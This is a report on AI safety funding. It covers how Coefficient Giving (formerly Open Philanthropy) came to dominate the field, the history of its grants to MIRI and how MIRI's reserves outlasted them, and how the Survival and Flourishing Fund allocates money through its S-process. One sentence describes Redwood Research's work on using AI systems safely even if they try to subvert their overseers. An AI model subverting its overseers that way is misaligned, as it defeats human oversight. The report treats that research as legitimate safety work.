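# AI safety organizations that pursued strategies their largest funder did not favor

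## The largest funder of AI safety and what it preferred to fund

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. The field includes researchers who study how AI systems behave, analysts who work on rules for AI companies, and campaigners who want to slow or stop AI development. AI companies and government institutes do some of this work. Much of the rest depends on philanthropy, and most of the philanthropic money has come from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

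Several safety organizations have followed strategies that the field's largest funder declined to support, gave low priority to or argued against. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, calls for a halt to the development of AI smarter than humans. PauseAI and other campaigns also call for a pause or a ban. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a website where much of the field's discussion takes place. The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for binding regulation until it closed in 2025. These groups' funding is at least partly documented. Whether their histories show much about a dominant funder's influence on a field is harder to determine and depends on how that funder works.

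### Donor, foundation and adviser

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said the couple chose to build an adviser that other donors could also use, instead of hiring people at the foundation. She chairs Open Philanthropy's board, so the two organizations are closely tied although formally separate. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history Open Philanthropy worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

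The new name was meant to signal that the funder served a wider range of donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. That figure passed $200 million the following year, out of a total of more than $1 billion across all causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Those causes include AI safety, global health, farm animal welfare and housing policy. Other causes can receive larger sums than AI safety. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028.

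A typical AI safety grant starts with a grantmaker at Coefficient, who finds or receives a proposal and investigates it. Since a reorganization in 2026, most grants need active approval from only one other person at Coefficient. Good Ventures then usually funds the grant. A proposal can fail at any of these stages, for quite different reasons.

Many proposals fail at Coefficient without anyone objecting to the group's strategy. In May 2026, its AI team advertised for staff in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and a reader asked below the post why several respected organizations still had room for more money. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that some wanted to diversify their donors, while others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard for funding. The grantmaker added that some had grown since their last grant but nobody had had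 time to reassess them, and that others were still waiting in the queue. A refusal on grounds like these is weak evidence of what the funder thinks of an organization's ideas.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that the organization, which advises Good Ventures, sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that the foundation chooses not to pursue, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. Good Ventures has no program staff to overrule its adviser, so these refusals are in effect the donors' own decisions. Coefficient Giving can and does take such proposals to other donors.

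The donors can also act independently of their adviser. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, long after Open Philanthropy's own grants to it had ended. When the funder does not support an organization, the reason may be an overworked grantmaker, a considered judgment by the adviser's staff or a personal preference of the two donors, and applicants often cannot tell which.

### How much of the money comes from one place

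Funders' public grant lists and announcements allow a rough count for 2025 and a rougher forecast for 2026, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Smaller funders together | under 30 | about 50 |
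| **Coefficient's share** | **about 72%** | **about 56%** |

Longview advises wealthy donors and directs most of its funding through recommendations to them. Most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF allocates it using several evaluators' judgments of how much each additional dollar to each applicant would be worth. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in the AI company OpenAI.

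Nearly every number in the table is an estimate. The $400 million for Coefficient adds up public grants from two of its funds and leaves out any grants it did not publish. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post, gives lower totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, counting technical safety, security and field-building. Using $351 million lowers the 2025 share to about 70 percent, which barely changes the conclusion. The 2026 figure for Longview is less certain because it was calculated by doubling the growth in Longview's reported total during the first half of the year.

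Some dollars are also counted twice. FAR.AI, a research organization, makes grants to academics, and its *Grantmaking* page attributes the money for them to a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that Coefficient funds, started making small grants in 2026, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund passes some of its grants through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects openly. Adding up what each body hands out therefore overstates the total and makes the field look less dependent on one source than it is. However, some of what Coefficient directed in 2025 came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, so their own share of the field's money that year must have been somewhat lower than the share Coefficient directed.

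For 2026 that caveat hardly matters, because *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* put the expected AI giving from Good Ventures alone at around $1 billion. In a March letter, the CEO still warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically during the year. But Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the forecasts hold, the dominant funder's spending will have more than doubled, but its share will have shrunk because other large donors arrived at the same time.

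Those other donors may be less independent than they appear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes both depend heavily on the value of AI companies, but gives no figures for either man's holdings. If so, a crash in AI shares would hit the largest funder and one of the main alternatives to it at the same time.

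### What the money has gone to

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the funder's preferences to a split in the field around 2015. MIRI's researchers held that making a superhuman AI safe was an extremely difficult technical problem, and that AI might at some point improve very suddenly. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano thought the problem more tractable and expected gradual progress, which would make it sensible to experiment on current systems, learn from each generation and work closely with the companies building them. Open Philanthropy acted on this second view, most controversially with a $30 million grant to OpenAI. But it also funded people who disagreed with it. By 2023 it had administered $330 million in grants for the field, some of which helped sustain MIRI.

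*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, divides the current program into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do. The adviser has paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators run on new models before release, and for Epoch AI, which publishes data on the growth of AI. Safeguards include research on detecting and containing misbehavior in AI systems, and policy research at think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security. Capacity is mostly training, through programs such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. The adviser first supported MATS in 2019 with $250,000, when it was a side project of some Stanford students.

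Spending on technical research has grown especially quickly, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to the CEO's letter. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers, received $36 million in November 2025. That grant is slightly more than the Long-Term Future Fund, a well-known source of small grants, has paid out in total. The fund has made over 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, and is now closing, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

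In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says that $108 million is the base and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient will be its only funder at first.

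The policy work that the adviser supports happens mostly out of public view, in think tanks, in government offices where its grantees place fellows, and in technical discussions about standards. One of the adviser's senior grantmakers, speaking personally, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years, and called public argument necessary but far from sufficient. The grantmaker also wanted people who expect catastrophe to make their case loudly and often. Berger and Oehlsen also value "building broad public awareness."

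The adviser never ruled out advocacy in general. Berger and Oehlsen favor rules in proportion to the risk, and their examples of useful policy include safety standards, company commitments and laws that require large developers to adopt certain practices, but not a pause or ban on development. They also think it very important for democracies to keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries, which is hard to reconcile with any halt that only one side observes. Campaigners for a ban generally reply that they want an international agreement, so the disagreement is partly about whether such an agreement is achievable.

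### Former grantees, groups never funded, and grantees who disagree

An organization can be at odds with its field's largest funder in several ways, and the consequences for its budget differ a good deal.

MIRI is a former Open Philanthropy grantee that received money for technical research and later turned to public advocacy. Lightcone is also a former grantee, but in its case the funder changed more than the grantee did. Good Ventures withdrew from several kinds of work in 2024, and Lightcone lost its support. Former grantees can live on past grants for a while, and they built their reputations partly with the funder's money, so their survival is weak evidence that an organization could have managed without the funder from the start.

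PauseAI and the Center for AI Policy never had the funder's backing, so they gave up no income from it when they chose their positions. Any funder pressure on such groups comes earlier and is less visible. It can affect whether founders start a group at all, whether the group can hire, and whether other donors take the funder's refusal as a warning.

The remaining possibility is that a current grantee disagrees and keeps its grants. Berger and Oehlsen cite two grantee research groups whose papers supported opposite answers on whether AI models make biological attacks easier. RAND wrote the more reassuring one. This is decent evidence that the adviser tolerates disagreement about facts. Disagreement about strategy is harder to document, since a grantee that keeps quiet to protect its income leaves no record of disagreeing. None of the organizations above is in this group today, so a history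 based on them will miss any pressure such grantees face.

### Reserves, matching gifts and tax status

A nonprofit that loses a donor can keep operating on its reserves, the money it already holds. Its runway is how long that money will last with no new income. An organization with $6 million in the bank that spends $2 million a year has a runway of three years. If it doubles its staff, the runway falls to about half that. A group can therefore survive for years after its grants end without finding anyone to replace them.

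Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal matching gifts, in which a donor adds, say, one dollar for every dollar that others give, up to some limit. It also describes a more common, implicit match, which arises because many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If a group limits Good Ventures to just under half of its budget, each dollar from another donor makes room for nearly one more dollar from Good Ventures. If the limit is a third, each outside dollar makes room for 50 cents. A group that the funder has turned down gets no match, so it needs roughly twice as much from other donors to reach the same budget as a group with the limit near half.

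Tax status also matters, mainly for groups that want to change the law. US nonprofits in this field are usually either 501(c)(3)s or 501(c)(4)s, named after the paragraphs of the tax code that define them. Donors to a 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the organization may spend only a limited part of its budget on lobbying. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. Some campaigns set up one of each.

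Private foundations face tighter lobbying rules than public charities or 501(c)(4)s. Good Ventures operates through a private foundation, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site. A private foundation that pays for lobbying owes a 20 percent tax on the amount, and its managers can owe tax personally. It may give general support to a charity that does some lobbying if it does not earmark the money for lobbying. It may also give to a 501(c)(4), but only for charitable work, and it must track how the recipient spends the grant. Many foundations decide that such grants are not worth the trouble and legal risk. Donors who want to pay for lobbying tend to use their own after-tax money or a separate political organization.

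These rules could explain a refusal to fund the Center for AI Policy's work in Congress, at least by the foundation itself. They explain much less of the funder's differences with MIRI. In tax law, lobbying means taking a position on specific legislation, either to lawmakers or in appeals asking the public to contact them. A book or lecture that argues for stopping AI development without addressing a particular bill generally does not count as lobbying, so a foundation can fund it as freely as it funds a laboratory.

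## 2016–2022: MIRI's grants from Open Philanthropy and the reserves that outlasted them

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For several years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of machines smarter than people, and it co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main work. It was still small in 2016, when it spent about $1.8 million.

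MIRI's main research program at that point was Agent Foundations, a highly theoretical attempt to work out how a very capable system ought to reason. One problem, logical uncertainty, was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Another was how a system could reason reliably about computations similar to its own. In May 2016 MIRI added a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning. In 2017 it shifted much of its effort to new work that it mostly kept private. Nate Soares, its executive director, later described the part he was most excited about as a search for new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the process of small corrections by which neural networks learn.

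### The 2016 review and the first grant

Open Philanthropy's staff had been talking to MIRI for years, and those conversations helped persuade them to work on AI risk. But they found MIRI's research very hard to judge, because few people outside MIRI knew the subject and MIRI was not part of mainstream academia. So in 2016 Open Philanthropy organized a review of five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. It asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, partly to see what an additional hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, might have collaborated on.

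Four of the five results existed as papers or drafts. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) read each of these in detail, as did one or two outside academics. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on a method it called logical induction, and asked for confidentiality. Christiano and program officer Daniel Dewey heard it presented and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda as a whole. At the end, the advisers and grantmakers met for a full day to compare impressions.

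Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one clear exception. Open Philanthropy likened the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

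MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, their low opinion of the papers was weak evidence about progress. This position was also awkward for MIRI, because it left outsiders with no quick way to check the work. The judgment about relevance was weak for a different reason, which was that Amodei and Christiano disagreed with MIRI about how hard AI safety would be, a question that divided the field. But Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work, so the review did not simply follow that division.

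Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It thought its assessment might well be wrong, in which case MIRI's work could be very valuable, especially since other funders were unlikely to support it. It expected a grant to bring more technical people into a neglected field and sustain an unusual approach. The advisers and grantmakers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early and detailed description of the problem of aligning an AI's values. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and part of the grant was compensation for that.

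Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, and that this had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid of being associated with it. It worried, too, about MIRI's limited contact with academia and its lack of hands-on experience with machine learning.

A grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers felt they could defend any amount between zero and that figure, and they chose $500,000 because it most accurately signaled their attitude. They expected to renew the grant after a year but warned that support was unlikely to continue two or three years later without a stronger case for the research.

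MIRI described the award as its largest grant so far (MIRI 2016), but it did not yet depend on the money. That year's fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 donors, according to MIRI, and one donor, Blake Borgeson, gave $300,000.

### Larger grants on much the same assessment

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a far larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy's advisers rated highly had reviewed MIRI's logical induction work very favorably. Second, Open Philanthropy had made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a big one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. Its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical of the research on balance, but it had become more confident that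 the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reports that MIRI conservatively estimated it could usefully spend about $2.5 million a year in 2018–2020, and that Open Philanthropy offered half of this on condition that MIRI raised the rest elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of any group's funding, so that grantees would not depend on it too heavily. The estimate was much too low. MIRI spent an average of $5.8 million a year over those three years, and this grant alone would have covered only about a fifth of that.

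Open Philanthropy later made a smaller grant of $150,000 for a separate program. It intended the money for stipends to programmers and other technical people who wanted to move into AI safety.

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another two-year grant while an earlier one was still running. MIRI (2019) reported the original amount as $2,112,500, and an addition that November raised it to $2,652,500. This time a committee set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the members as staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the applicants. The applicants were all large grantees associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Members read materials from each organization and met to discuss them, then each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organizations, with the option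 of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals, so MIRI's amount depended partly on how the members rated the other groups.

Open Philanthropy said it wanted a committee because it had found it hard to decide how much each of these grantees should get and did not think it was giving them enough oversight. It added that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations had been deeper than they were.

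In February 2020, the same committee set the last and largest grant at $7,703,750 over two years. As in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy's support grew almost ninefold, from $500,000 to $4.38 million a year, while its published opinion of the research improved once, largely because of one reviewer. In 2016 it expected to do a more thorough reassessment two years later, but it published no new technical review with the 2019 or 2020 grants. By then MIRI was keeping most of its results private. The committee may have seen more than the public did, but outsiders could not tell what it thought of the newer research.

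### How much of MIRI's spending the grants covered

Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give MIRI's spending for each year. The table compares it with Open Philanthropy's payments, in millions of dollars:

| Year | From Open Philanthropy | MIRI's spending | Payments as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 28% |
| 2017 | 1.25 | 2.12 | 59% |
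| 2018 | 1.40 | 3.66 | 38% |
| 2019 | 2.85 | 6.05 | 47% |
| 2020 | 4.38 | 7.72 | 57% |
| 2021 | 4.38 | 6.81 | 64% |
| 2022 | 0 | 5.33 | 0% |

Some payment dates are inferred from MIRI's announcements, which give the installments but not always the dates. In the table, the $540,000 addition to the 2019 grant is assumed to have arrived that year. The 2017 share makes MIRI look more dependent than it was, since Open Philanthropy made the award in October with MIRI's spending in later years in mind. From 2016 through 2021, the payments totaled $14.8 million, a little over half of MIRI's $28.1 million in spending.

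Other support did not keep up with MIRI's growth. Its December fundraisers brought in $2.5 million in 2017, $947,000 in 2018, and $601,120 in 2019, when the target was $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists several possible reasons without ranking them. The price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, was well below its 2017 level, and some donors were waiting for it to recover. Others objected to the secrecy of the research or felt unable to evaluate it. Nobody gave more than $100,000 during the campaign. MIRI started 2020 with enough cash for 1.2 to 1.4 years.

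The 2020 grant took Open Philanthropy past its usual limit of half. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new money and the rest of the 2019 grant would together cover roughly 60 percent of its budget for the next two years, which proved accurate. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was supposed to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. The rest was to come from Moskovitz and Tuna through Good Ventures, whose *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists the foundation's part as $6,243,750. If Good Ventures also paid the remainder of the 2019 grant, its total for 2020 and 2021 was $7.3 million, almost exactly half of what MIRI spent. That may be a coincidence, as Open Philanthropy did not explain the figure in those terms. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership with Delo, and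 other funders, whom MIRI did not name, supplied his share instead.

### The gifts of 2020 and 2021

MIRI received several smaller gifts in 2020. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research in the field, gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had been expecting. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000. MIRI's *May 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reports an anonymous donation of about $275,000 and a first grant of $340,000 through SFF, from Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. In December SFF awarded another $563,000.

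In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff were leaving. MIRI decided against a winter fundraiser because it already had strong support for the year and wanted more solid plans before making a case to donors.

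Five months later, MIRI received far more than any of its fundraisers had raised. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two gifts. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor had donated 3,001 MKR, a token whose holders vote on how a lending project on Ethereum is run, and MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The same person had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017, which was MIRI's largest donation up to then, as a newsletter republished by the Future of Life Institute noted at the time. The other gift, which surprised MIRI, was 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

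The two gifts add up to almost $20 million, about a third more than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in total. Both donors had supported MIRI during the cryptocurrency boom of 2017, so MIRI had found this alternative to Open Philanthropy years before it needed one. But the size and timing of the gifts depended heavily on another surge in cryptocurrency prices, which MIRI could not have planned for.

### How the money lasted until 2025

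The anonymous donor also limited how quickly MIRI could spend the larger gift. MIRI could use at most $2.5 million in each year from 2021 through 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. At the end of 2022, this limit still kept MIRI from spending $10.6 million of its reserves.

The tax filings allow a year-by-year calculation, again in millions of dollars. The fourth column shows what income and spending do not explain, which is probably mostly gains and losses on investments that MIRI had not yet sold.

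| Year | Income | Spending | Other changes | Reserves at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | +0.8 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | +1.3 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | −2.4 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | +0.9 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | +0.6 | 15.2 |

Donors gave MIRI a total of $33.4 million in 2020 and 2021, slightly more than the $33.2 million it spent from 2020 through 2024. Donations from 2022 through 2024 came to $3.4 million, less than a fifth of spending in those years, but at the end of 2024 MIRI still had most of the reserves it held at the start of 2020.

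The cryptocurrency gifts mattered most. Without them, and with everything else unchanged, MIRI would have run out of money around the beginning of 2024. Without Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, it would still have had about $7.5 million at the end of 2024, roughly a year's spending. In practice, MIRI would have cut costs or asked donors for help long before its money ran out. Open Philanthropy was also covering more than half of MIRI's expenses in 2020 and 2021, which allowed MIRI to save most of the cryptocurrency gifts.

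In 2016, Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop putting extra time into fundraising if MIRI could run on $3–4 million a year and had two years of reserves. At the end of 2021, MIRI had enough reserves for more than four years, even though it was spending at a much higher rate. MIRI began scaling back its alignment program in late 2020 and 2021, which also helped the reserves last. Its spending in 2022 was nearly a third lower than in 2020.

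MIRI cited the large donations and its reduced research as reasons it had not needed to raise money (MIRI, 2024). It planned a fundraiser for 2024 but called it off because costs were lower than expected and its stocks and bonds had done well. It held its next fundraiser in December 2025, when it expected its reserves to fall to $10 million by the end of the year (MIRI, 2025).

### Why no further grant followed

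Open Philanthropy awarded its last grant to MIRI in February 2020 to cover 2020 and 2021, so a renewal would have been due around the beginning of 2022. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that MIRI did not adopt its new strategy of policy work and public communication until 2023. The lack of a renewal in 2022 therefore cannot have been a reaction to that strategy.

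It is fairly certain that Open Philanthropy made no later grant to MIRI. MIRI's October 2025 *Top Contributors* list gives Open Philanthropy's total as $14,758,050. The four general support grants and the stipend grant add up to within $2,000 of that figure.

The reason the grants ended is undocumented. Open Philanthropy's published grant write-ups do not describe the 2020 award as final, and MIRI's funding updates mention neither a later application nor a refusal. MIRI may not have asked, since it had more money than ever before and was unsure what research to do next. If it did ask, Open Philanthropy had ordinary grounds for declining, because it considered how much more money a group could use and MIRI had just given up on its main project. Open Philanthropy also dissolved the committee that had set MIRI's last two grants in February 2022 and gave its work to other teams. Some of the people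 deciding may also have turned against MIRI, but the dates and amounts of the grants would be the same whether or not they had.

From 2023 on, MIRI's new strategy could have given Open Philanthropy a reason not to resume its grants. At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of the funders who had backed its alignment research in 2019 would want to support its communications and policy work. Open Philanthropy had been the largest of those funders, so the remark suggests that MIRI had no clear answer from it about funding the new strategy. However, MIRI was writing about its past funders in general and might not have announced a refusal publicly.

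## 2019–2025: Other funders and how they chose whom to support

Organizations that Open Philanthropy turned down had few other large donors to approach. The main one was Jaan Tallinn, who gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that both makes grants and campaigns for limits on AI, became a major funder after a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund made smaller grants.

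### Jaan Tallinn and SFF

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had received the money from Tallinn. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects applications and organizes their evaluation, and donors then decide what to pay. Its size each year therefore depends on how much Tallinn and any other participating donors give.

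The rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, together with the 2025 round, add up as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Total for the year's rounds |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 34.9 |

The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants. In most rounds SFF gave more than the top of its estimate. In 2025 it expected to recommend $10–20 million but recommended $34.3 million. The extra money was good for applicants, but its unpredictability made it hard for them to plan.

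Many of Tallinn's published priorities concern restricting AI development, including speed limits on AI, certification of data centers, liability laws, labeling requirements, committees with veto power, and off-switches. He also wants to support constructive work, such as AI that assists human thinking and controls built into computer chips. His priorities are considerably closer to those of the pause campaigns than Coefficient Giving's published strategy is. SFF's evaluators take his list as guidance but may support applicants outside it.

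The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also makes grants through two channels alongside its main rounds. In the first, about 40 individuals, called speculators, have a combined budget of roughly $20 million for fast grants (*SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, 2025). This is a kind of regranting, since each speculator awards money on their own judgment. Applicants need a speculation grant to be guaranteed consideration in a main round. The second channel is an Initiative Committee, in which Tallinn, two SFF advisers and two to five anonymous voters discuss grants that nobody has applied for. In 2024 its grants included $700,000 to Longview Philanthropy and $600,000 to Epoch AI.

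### How the S-process divides a budget

SFF calls its allocation method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Tallinn first chooses a panel of evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. He looks for varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning people, and chooses partly at random.

The evaluators read applications, interview some of the applicants and draw a curve for each group they want to fund, showing the value of each additional dollar. In the version SFF used in 2021, an evaluator set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent between those two points. If the curve is a straight line, the next dollar to a group that has received *x* dollars is worth *a*(1 − *x*/*c*), where *a* is the value of the first dollar and *c* is the amount at which more money becomes useless.

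Over several meetings, the evaluators discuss the cases where they disagree most and revise their curves. Tallinn reads their notes, then draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting that evaluator direct another dollar.

Software then allocates the money in steps of $1,000. At each step it picks the evaluator whom Tallinn currently values most and assigns the $1,000 to the group at the top of that evaluator's list. Every curve accounts for what the group has already received, so once any evaluator has funded a group, all of them value its next dollar less. The steps repeat until the budget runs out, and Tallinn can adjust the results before he pays.

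In this invented example, two evaluators, Ana and Ben, divide $1 million among three applicants. The funder trusts them equally, so each directs $500,000. Ana thinks a campaign to ban advanced AI is by far the best applicant, while Ben thinks it would do harm. The curves are straight lines, and each cell gives the value of the first dollar and the amount at which further money becomes useless.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben | S-process gives | Committee gives |
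|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 10, $1,000,000 | opposed | $500,000 | $0 |
| Laboratory | 4, $800,000 | 8, $800,000 | $350,000 | $600,000 |
| Think tank | 3, $600,000 | 6, $600,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |

Ana's whole share goes to the campaign because, even after $500,000, another dollar there is worth 5 to her, more than the first dollar to either of the others. Ben's first $200,000 goes to the laboratory. After that, another dollar to the laboratory is worth 6 to him, the same as the first dollar to the think tank. His remaining $300,000 goes equally to the laboratory and the think tank.

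The last column shows a committee that must agree on every grant. Ben vetoes the campaign, so it gets nothing even though the other evaluator thought it was the best use of the money. The two evaluators average their curves for the other applicants.

The veto matters more here than the averaging does. If Ben scored the campaign at zero and the committee averaged all the curves, the campaign would get $400,000. Open Philanthropy's committee of 2019 and 2020 averaged its members' proposals, so it could also fund a group that only some of them liked. In the S-process, unlike in averaging, an opponent's low score cannot reduce what an enthusiast gives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intended this, and according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favors groups that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over groups that every evaluator is excited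 to fund. In that round, some evaluators publicly disendorsed grants that others had recommended.

The funder still has a lot of control. If he let Ana direct only $100,000, the campaign would get at most $100,000. An evaluator he does not trust cannot get anyone funded, however enthusiastic the evaluator is.

Applicants also have an incentive to ask for more than they need. An evaluator who thinks a group can use $200,000 will normally draw a curve that reaches zero there, so the last dollars before that point lose out to almost any other use. If the group can describe plausible uses for $400,000, the evaluator can extend the curve, and the group is much more likely to get the $200,000 it needs.

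### The 2025 round

The 2025 round had 12 evaluators, with six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track. The Freedom and Fairness evaluators reviewed applications from applicants who requested their attention and many from applicants who did not. The round also had a simulated evaluator whose curves averaged everyone else's.

The totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) suggest how much Tallinn's weighting of the evaluators matters. The six Main Track evaluators directed an average of $2.5 million each ($15 million in total), the three Freedom Track evaluators $4.7 million each ($14 million in total), and the Fairness Track evaluators $600,000 each. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to direct only $2–4 million in total.

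MIRI's result closely resembles the campaign's in the example. MIRI was awarded $1,607,000, of which the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 and the Main Track $46,000. The Fairness Track and the synthetic evaluator recommended nothing. By contrast, the Main Track recommended $1,245,000 of the $1,311,000 awarded to Lightcone Infrastructure.

This does not prove that the Main Track thought poorly of MIRI. Two of its six members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, worked for MIRI, and SFF's conflict-of-interest rules, at least in 2021, barred evaluators from funding their own organizations. An evaluator may also give a group nothing because someone else has already given it enough. But the breakdown shows that MIRI could get a large award without broad financial backing from the panel.

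Awards could also change greatly between years. MIRI received only $54,000 in SFF's 2024 round, about a thirtieth of its 2025 award. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) confirms that Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track in both years, so new evaluators cannot fully explain the difference. MIRI's shrinking reserves may have made its request more persuasive, or Tallinn may have given the track more money to direct.

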